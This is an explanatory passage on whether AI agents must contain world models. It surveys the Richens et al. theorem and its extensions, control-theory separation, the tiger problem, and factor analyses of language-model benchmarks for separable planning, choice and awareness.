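In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that agents could do without explicit models. He rejected dividing an intelligent system into units that pass representations to one another, as when a perception module sends a map to a planner. He built robots from parallel "activity producers", each connected directly to the world through perception and action. One might steer away from obstacles while another heads for open space. His robots operated without supervision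 in ordinary offices. Brooks also held that the world is its own best model, since a robot that can see a wall does not need to remember the wall's location.

A later historical review, also called *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes Brooks as noting that critics often thought he advocated no representation at all. Other passages in the review argue only against the assumption that an agent needs an objective model whose entries match things in the world one to one.

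### A theorem about general agents

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. They use the formal model from the first section, except that the agent always sees the true state and receives goals instead of rewards. The environment has a finite number of states, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

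A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, and the number of sub-goals is its *depth*, n. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have either to repair a machine, which takes a fixed series of steps, or to find an engineer and report the fault.

The agent's *failure rate* δ is the fraction by which its probability of reaching a goal may fall short of the best possible agent's. If the best possible agent would reach a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with a δ of 0.1 must reach it with probability at least 0.72. This must hold for every goal of depth n or less.

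Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The limit shrinks as the goals get deeper or the agent gets more reliable. For P = 0.5:

| Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
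|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 1001 | 0.9 | 0.071 |

The agent in the bottom row may be only a tenth as likely to succeed as the best possible agent. But it manages this on goals with up to 1,001 sub-goals, so its choices must reveal the probability about as accurately as those of the far more reliable agent in the row above.

The limit is less demanding for rare events. If P is 0.01, the agent in the middle row could have an error of 0.015, which is larger than P, so the theorem does not require it to distinguish a one-in-a-hundred event from an impossible one.

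### Reading the model from the agent's choices

In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot has to push a sticky door ten times, returning to the same spot after each push. Each push opens the door with probability 0.7, but the researcher does not know this. The robot can press a green button and then aim for at most r openings, or press a red button and then aim for more than r. It cannot change the door's probability of opening, so its chance of success depends only on which button it presses.

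| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Red |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Red |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Green |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Green |

The best possible robot switches from red to green when r reaches 7, the median number of openings. A researcher who sees this can infer that the door opens about 70 percent of the time. A less reliable robot may switch in the wrong place, but only where the two options have similar chances of success. With a δ of 0.4, it could still press red at 7, because red's chance of success (0.38) is more than 60 percent of green's (0.62), but not at 8. Increasing the number of pushes makes the estimate more precise, but it also makes the goal deeper.

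Richens and colleagues tried a version of this method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents with more training handled deeper goals, and the probabilities estimated from their choices were more accurate. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them, but the average error still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The method can therefore work on agents that the theorem does not cover, at least in a small simulated environment.

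### Agents that need to know less

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with immediate outcomes needs no world model. If one button opens a door with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.5, the agent should press the first, and it should still do so if the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01. It has to know which action is best but not how likely that action is to work, so we can't infer either probability from its choices, even if they are perfect. An agent can therefore choose well without a world model, although it needs one to succeed reliably at a wide range of long-term goals.

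An agent with only one long-term goal falls between these cases. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much an observer learns about an environment from seeing the best policy for a single reward function. The answer, in bits, is the number of states times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, although a full description of the environment requires 1,900 separate probabilities.

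A policy picks one of 5 actions in each of 20 states, so there are 5²⁰ possible policies. If every environment is equally likely beforehand, each policy is the best one in an equal share of them. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the possible environments to one part in 5²⁰. The observer then knows the best action in each state, but most details of the environment remain unknown. MuZero is consistent with this, since it played well with a model that was accurate mainly for the actions it tended to take.

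Real agents also have uneven skills. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that a single failure rate for all goals is unrealistic. They prove that if an imperfect agent chooses its actions using only the current state and the goal, then for any δ below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, at which it does worse than δ allows. This does not contradict Richens and colleagues, who set a maximum depth and let the agent use its history. Memory matters for such goals because, for example, a robot in a hallway that has to visit the kitchen and then the bedroom needs to remember whether it has been to the kitchen.

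Lu and colleagues instead give a guarantee for one transition at a time, which requires good performance only on goals that test that transition. A shopping agent may know exactly what the checkout button does and be wrong about pages it never uses. For δ below 0.5, the error is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this gives a limit of 0.083 at depth 11, about a third of the earlier limit, and 0.037 at depth 101, about half. But it never falls below 0.031, however deep the goals, while the limit from Richens and colleagues falls to 0.024 at depth 1,001. The certification procedure also takes the true probability as an input, so a tester can use it to check what an agent knows about a transition only if the tester already knows that transition's probability.

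### Randomness and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

When an agent acts at random, its performance can reveal less about what it knows. In the door example, the chances of the two outcomes add up to one, so a robot that picks a button by tossing a coin will succeed half the time. That is at least half as often as the best possible robot, so it achieves a δ of 0.5 without knowing anything about the door. Cifuentes's result requires δ to be below 0.5, and its limit on the error is looser than the limit for an agent that does not act at random. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the two limits at depth 201 are 0.079 and 0.053.

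The result for hidden states is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals in the proof have no time limit, so an agent can reach them by acting at random until it takes the right action in the right state. It needs to know the probability only when it first chooses which option to aim for. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without realizing it.

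Cifuentes acknowledges that this is odd and that the result may not hold if the agent is penalized for taking too long. The result also fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes, because when everything looks the same, an agent can perform perfectly on such goals without knowing any of the probabilities. The extension therefore shows that an agent may have to know how its world works (T in the formal model) even if its belief state contains almost no information about where it is.

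Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. Suppose the agent can choose between one success in a single attempt, with probability p, and s failures in a row, with probability (1 − p)ˢ. If it always chooses the likelier option, and it chooses three failures over one success but one success over four failures, p must lie between about 0.28 and 0.32.

### What does not follow

The model may not be explicit. Richens and colleagues recover it from the agent's policy, so the information could be spread across thousands of connections or across a collection of Brooks's activity producers. The theorem conflicts with the hope of building a general agent that doesn't have to learn how the world works. Brooks's office robots are consistent with it because they didn't have to pursue whatever goal someone gave them.

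An older result shows how little "having a model" can mean. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out that the 1970 proof covers only some good regulators. They prove instead that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to new information.

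But the beliefs depend on the observer's interpretation, and they may be trivial. Suppose a heater runs at constant power and happens to keep a well-insulated room between 19 and 25 degrees. An observer can say the heater believes the temperature is in that range, but this belief never changes. If this counted as awareness, almost everything would be aware. The theorem about general agents sets a higher standard, because the probabilities it recovers have to match the real ones.

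Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem proves the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent could look up the right action for every goal and history in a huge table, without planning, and a researcher could still work out the probabilities from the table's entries. Whoever or whatever compiled the table must have done the planning, as Stockfish did for the chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained.

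The model need not include the agent itself either, since it covers only the states of the environment. An agent would have to know what happens when someone adds to its computing power only if such events were among those states and its goals depended on them. The theorem therefore gives limited support to Carlsmith's expectation that planning and strategic awareness will arise together.

In the environments the theorem covers, general competence requires knowledge of how the environment works, but an agent may have that knowledge and still plan badly. A probe might then find knowledge that the agent's choices do not reveal. Since general competence cannot occur without knowledge in these environments, there can be no double dissociation between them. This conclusion does not extend to awareness of the current situation, which the original theorem assumes.

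### When estimation and control can be designed apart

Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, has a case in which awareness and action separate almost perfectly. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes it using these equations:

- the state changes by s′ = As + Ba + w, where a is the action and w is random noise;
- the sensor reading is o = Cs + v, where v is more noise;
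- the cost of each step is sᵀQs + aᵀRa, which for single numbers is Qs² + Ra².

The system is linear, the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), and the cost function is quadratic. For example, s could be a drone's distance above its target height. The cost function penalizes the drone for being too high or too low and for using its motors.

If the drone's exact height were known, the best action would be a = −Ks, where K is calculated from A, B, Q and R. With K = 0.5, a drone 2 meters too high would apply a downward correction of 1. When the height is uncertain, a *Kalman filter* estimates it by predicting the new height from the last estimate and action, then adjusting the prediction toward the new sensor reading. Under the *separation principle*, the best controller uses the estimate ŝ in place of the true height, so the action is a = −Kŝ. Acting as if the best estimate were certain is called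 *certainty equivalence*.

This works because the drone's actions do not affect how uncertain its height estimate is. The filter can account for how much each action changes the height, and the action does not affect the accuracy of the next reading. The average value of s² is ŝ² plus the variance of the estimate. The controller can reduce only ŝ², so the variance does not affect which action is best.

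An engineer who fits a better height sensor has to redesign the filter but can keep K. If saving battery power becomes more important, she has to change K but can keep the filter. This is the strongest kind of separability in construction, although the filter and K both rely on A and B and so share a world model.

### The tiger problem

Separation of this kind fails when actions change what the agent learns. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. The tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. The agent earns 10 points for opening the door with the reward and loses 100 for opening the one with the tiger. It can also listen, which loses it 1 point and correctly indicates the tiger's side 85 percent of the time. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

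If the agent hears the tiger on the left once and opens the right door, the average result is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If it listens twice and hears the tiger on the same side both times, the chance that the tiger is there is 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or 97 percent.

| Evidence | Chance of choosing the right door | Average result of opening it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | −45 |
| One listen | 85% | −6.5 |
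| Two agreeing listens | 97% | +6.7 |

Leaving aside the penalty for listening, an agent that treated its best guess as certain would open a door after one listen, expecting to gain 10 points, but would lose 6.5 on average. It would not listen again, because it would treat the tiger's location as already known. Unlike the drone, which can ignore its uncertainty, this agent has to take it into account when planning.

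Over the long run, and with future rewards slightly discounted, the best policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. This takes 2.7 listens on average and yields a net gain of about 4 points per door. Waiting for a lead of three would raise the net gain to about 5.2 points per door, but each door would take longer, so the average gain per step would fall from 1.08 to 0.98 points.

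How certain the agent should be before it opens a door therefore depends on the payoffs. If meeting the tiger lost the agent only 10 points, opening a door after one listen would be worth +7. An engineer can still write the belief update separately, but she cannot decide how much the agent should find out without knowing the payoffs and what the agent will do next.

Kaelbling and colleagues also show that the finished agent does not need an explicit belief state. They convert the best policy into a *plan graph*, a diagram in which each node specifies an action and each observation leads to the next node. For the tiger problem, the graph amounts to a counter that starts at zero, goes up when the agent hears the tiger on the right, and goes down when the agent hears it on the left. The agent opens the left door when the counter reaches 2, opens the right door when it reaches −2, and otherwise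 listens.

The designers needed probabilities to find this policy, but the agent can follow it without calculating any. A single number records both what the agent has learned about the tiger and how far it is through its plan. If listening were only 65 percent accurate, the agent would need a lead of five instead of two, so the counter would have to hold more values.

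## Whether the abilities rise and fall together across models

A single counter can store both what one agent has learned and how far it has got through its plan. Planning and awareness could still vary independently across models, which is what separability across systems means. Researchers study such questions by collecting many models' scores on many tests and checking which scores rise and fall together.

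### Inferring abilities from test scores

*Factor analysis* explains the correlations between tests by a small number of hidden abilities, called factors. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general intelligence was responsible. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between test-takers. If every pair among K tests has the same positive correlation r, this first component explains the following share of the variance:

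(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

If every pair of five tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component explains 60 percent of the variance in scores. At a correlation of 0.9, it explains 92 percent. Even with five unrelated tests it would explain 20 percent, and somewhat more in a small sample by chance, so researchers use parallel analysis to compare the result with random data of the same size. In people, the first component typically explains 40 to 60 percent, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

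*Item response models* work with individual questions. If a test-taker has ability θ and a question has difficulty b, the chance of a correct answer is σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The chance is 50 percent when θ − b is 0, 88 percent when it is 2, and 27 percent when it is −1.

Some questions need two abilities. A *compensatory* model adds the two margins, so strength in one ability makes up for weakness in the other. A *non-compensatory* model turns each margin into a probability and multiplies the results. With margins of +2 and −1, they predict:

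- Compensatory: σ(2 − 1) = σ(1) = 0.73
- Non-compensatory: σ(2) · σ(−1) = 0.88 × 0.27 = 0.24

Increasing the stronger margin to +4 raises the compensatory prediction to 0.95 but the non-compensatory one only to 0.26. The driver who mistakes Mill Street for a parallel street is a non-compensatory case, because more careful route planning will not get her to the station.

### Two abilities within planning

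Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested these models on ACPBench-Hard, a set of 1,040 questions about planning puzzles. Some questions concern single steps, such as which actions are possible now or what an action would change. Others concern what is reachable, such as whether a fact can ever become true. In one cargo puzzle, the model had to name an action that could never become possible. Unloading a package from the airplane at a place without an airport would have been a correct answer, but the model named a flight the airplane could have made immediately.

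The researchers tested open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families. The models answered directly, reasoned in writing first, or worked as agents that kept notes on their search in files. The researchers treated each model in each condition as a separate test-taker and compared item response models with one to four abilities. A non-compensatory model with two abilities did best on two standard criteria that reward a close fit and penalize extra parameters. One ability mattered mostly for questions about single steps, and the other mostly for questions about what is reachable. The table shows how each ability changed with model size and condition, in the same units as the margins above.

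| Change | Judging single steps | Working out what is reachable |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model (per unit of log size) | +4.34 | +0.07 |
| Written reasoning instead of a direct answer | +1.81 | −0.39 |
| Agent with notes instead of a direct answer | +1.97 | −1.19 |

If planning were a single ability, larger models and longer reasoning should have helped with both kinds of question. But the hardest kind, which asked models to name an action that could never become possible, was so difficult that improvement would have been hard to detect. The models answered only 2.9 percent of these questions correctly.

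The statistical case for two abilities is also weaker than it looks. One of the criteria, the Bayesian information criterion, penalizes extra parameters more heavily in larger samples. The published figures imply a sample size of nine, the number of models in that analysis. Counting each model once in each condition would give a sample size of 27, and the criterion would then favor a single ability. The other criterion does not depend on sample size. Adding the second ability also improved predictions of answers left out of the fitting, but only from 84.7 to 86.1 percent correct.

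The study also does not settle whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in the other. The compensatory model that Huang and colleagues tested uses only the sum of the two abilities, so it is in effect a one-ability model and could hardly have done better than one. The fuller version in *Dynamical Non-compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model Using Variational Approximation* (2026) would have been a fairer comparison because it gives each ability a different weight for each question.

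An experiment gives more direct evidence about what the models lacked. Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered 55.4 percent of the questions about whether a fact could become true. Its accuracy rose to 70.0 percent when it was given a complete list of reachable facts and fell to 36.9 percent with a partial list. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference. But on the two other kinds of reachability question, complete lists changed accuracy by only −1.5 and +3.1 points compared with ordinary written reasoning.

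When the model had to write a program to produce the list itself, its accuracy on the first kind of question fell to 35.4 percent. Most failures came from programs that described the puzzle or listed its states incorrectly. Some of the apparent weakness in planning may therefore come from a faulty world model.

Huang and colleagues also trained a probe on the Qwen3.5 models' internal activity to predict whether a proposed answer was valid. The probe was right 66 percent of the time, while the models' own judgments were right 50 percent of the time, no better than chance. The probe did best on questions about what an action would change, at 88 percent, but was right only about 58 percent of the time on two of the three kinds of reachability question. As with Luo and colleagues' grid agents, the probe may have computed things that the models had not.

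The largest models in the study had 27 billion parameters, and the pattern may not hold for the much stronger models that companies now sell. Both abilities are part of planning, and the study did not score how well a model read the puzzle or chose between actions it had already evaluated. The study suggests that planning may itself have separable parts, as do the opposite results of the two stroke patients on routes and beads.

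### One general factor across benchmarks

Analyses of broader collections of tests usually find one dominant factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), for example, found that a general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance across 12 tests. An exception from earlier that year, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors across 29 models: reasoning, comprehension and text prediction.

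A large general factor also appears in more recent analyses. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) used scores from 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. *One Capability or Many?* (August 2026) covers recent frontier models. The research group Epoch AI combined many benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

| Analysis | Data | Variance explained by the first factor or component |
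|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 tests | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 tests | 90% |
| *One Capability or Many?* | Frontier models | 79.4% |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 onward | About 50% |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the analyses used different tests and methods, but parallel analysis or a similar check supported one clear factor in all four. Epoch AI also found a small second component of borderline significance, which it called "Claudiness". Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better on agent tasks, and worse on vision and advanced mathematics, than expected from their general level.

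Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, even in different subjects. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, the median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and only slightly lower, at 0.68, between benchmarks in different categories.

However, these benchmarks mostly test mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and were not designed to separate planning, choice and awareness. To fix a bug, for example, a model has to understand the existing code, work out what a change would do, and choose a change. If every benchmark drew on all three abilities in the same proportions, the scores would rise and fall together even if the abilities were independent. A general factor would then reflect what the tests have in common, not a single ability in the models.

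Haznitrama and colleagues came closer to testing particular abilities by adapting three tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the model searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid reopening boxes already known to be empty. In another, it sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning. In the third, it completes a pattern. Across ten models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on 11 standard benchmarks.

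Scores on the image version of the pattern test, by contrast, had a correlation of only 0.09 with scores on the standard benchmarks. In the image version of the card test, weaker models made most of their errors after they had apparently found the right rule. They drifted from it or went back to one they had already eliminated, which looks more like a failure of choice than of inference. The correlations are rough because so few models were tested.

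### Games rated by what they demand

Games could separate the abilities better if some demanded mainly planning and others mainly memory or perception. *AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapted 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and the gaming platform Steam. Three people rated each game from 0 to 5 on seven demands: visual processing, coordination in space and time, memory, planning, learning hidden rules, physical reasoning and social reasoning. The researchers then grouped the models' scores by these ratings.

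Seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, played each game for two minutes of game time. The best averaged less than 10 percent of the median human score. The models averaged 15.5 percent in the 17 games that mainly demanded visual processing, 4.2 percent in the three that mainly demanded learning hidden rules, and 3.6 percent in the four that mainly demanded planning. Much better models now exist, so the low scores are weak evidence about current systems.

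The ratings are too sparse to isolate an ability. Memory was not the main demand of any game, and most games made several demands at once, so a model could fail a planning game because it misread the screen. Ying and colleagues tried to estimate how performance depended on all seven demands, but 100 games were too few for a robust result. None of the seven demands corresponds to decision making.

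Models came close to human scores only in games that made a high demand on a single ability, and did much worse as the number of demands grew. A non-compensatory model, in which strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another, would predict this. If a player had an independent 80 percent chance of meeting each demand, it would meet all three demands in a game only 51 percent of the time. But games with more demands may simply be harder.

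Ying and colleagues also compared the models' rankings on each demand with their rankings on existing tests. The planning ranking correlated at 0.82 with Blocksworld, a planning test. However, the overall game ranking correlated at 0.94 with an index of general ability, so the agreement on planning may only mean that some models are better at everything. It would be more useful to check whether the planning ranking agrees better with planning tests than with memory tests.

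### How separate abilities can improve together

Larger training runs can raise several abilities at once. Suppose that a model's planning and awareness scores each add the same effect of training size, with a variance of 4, to a separate part with a variance of 1. The separate parts are unrelated to each other and to size. The correlation between planning and awareness is then 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8 across all models, but zero among models of the same size.

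Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues from real data that differences in language model size can produce a dominant factor in benchmark scores. Standard factor analysis assumes that only hidden abilities explain the scores, which is reasonable for people but ignores the known size of a language model. When Kearns used a statistical model in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores, the dominant factor disappeared. The resulting ability estimates also predicted scores on new benchmarks better than estimates from an existing method that applies principal component analysis to benchmark scores.

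This does not prove that the abilities are separate, since size might raise one underlying ability that helps with everything. Removing the effect of size would then also remove that ability from the data.

Krakauer made a similar adjustment for release date, because later models tend to be better at everything. The first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent, and the average correlation between the five tests fell from 0.82 to 0.71. Steady progress therefore explains some, but not most, of the general factor. However, release date is only a rough guide to training, because companies often release small and large models together.

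Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on each separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on programming agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

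### Why a low correlation can also mislead

Random errors in two tests weaken the correlation between them. If a test's *reliability* is the share of its variance that is not noise, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Two tests of the same ability, each with a reliability of 0.5, would have an observed correlation of only 0.5. The noise that lowers reliability can be large. In Haznitrama and colleagues' easier image version of the box test, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 out of 1 over three identical runs, with a standard deviation of 0.38.

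Scores near the maximum or near zero cause a similar problem. If every model answers 99 percent of factual questions correctly, the awareness scores barely differ, and the little variation that remains may be chance. The correlation with planning could then be close to zero even if no model could plan without knowing those facts.

The choice of models also affects how closely test results match. Epoch AI points out that almost any two tests will rank models similarly when the models range from 2019 to 2025, because the newest models beat the oldest on everything. The rankings are more likely to differ for models released within a few months of each other.

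These problems make it hard to tell whether the general factor is weakening. On four older benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first component explained 92 percent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 percent among those from the next six months, and 64 percent among later ones. Krakauer suggests that models trained to reason at length have begun to specialize. But the last group contained only four models, and by then the leading models were close to the maximum score on some of the tests.

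### The test still missing

No study has measured planning, choice and awareness separately on the same tasks across many models. Li and colleagues' paired factual and action questions come closest, but they covered only 18 systems, and a wrong action could come from either bad planning or bad choice. Their questions about the next subgoal helped separate the two, but only for household tasks and a few systems.

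A fuller test could use a simulated robot that delivers parcels in a building with locked doors. For each situation, researchers would ask a model four kinds of question:

- *Awareness*: where are the robot and the parcel, and which doors are locked?
- *Planning*: given these facts, how many steps would remain after each possible action?
- *Choice*: given the facts and the remaining steps, which action should the robot take?
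- *Whole task*: given only the record of what has happened, which action should the robot take?

Because the researchers would supply correct answers to the earlier questions, a misreading would not lower the planning score, and a bad plan would not lower the choice score. The hardest part would be making the choice questions difficult enough. Picking the smallest of four numbers is trivial, and JEV, one of Li and colleagues' systems, made no mistakes when it received the facts without the long record. The questions might need distracting details, or a habit the model has to resist, like the driver's habit of going straight on. The researchers would also need separate questions to test self-knowledge.

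Each ability would need at least two different tests. If two awareness tests correlated with each other no more strongly than with a planning test, they would not be measuring a distinct ability. Haznitrama and colleagues treat about 100 models as the minimum for factor analysis. Versions of the same model should not count as fully independent. Researchers would also need to know how much computing power was used to train each model, so they could compare models with similar training.

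Even then, the correlations would not show whether improving one ability improves another. To test this, researchers could train a single model further, only on keeping track of where things are, and then repeat all four kinds of question. If its planning improved even when the researchers supplied the facts, the two abilities would probably share some of the same mechanisms. If the model improved only on the whole task, the training would have given it better information to plan with but would not have improved its planning ability.
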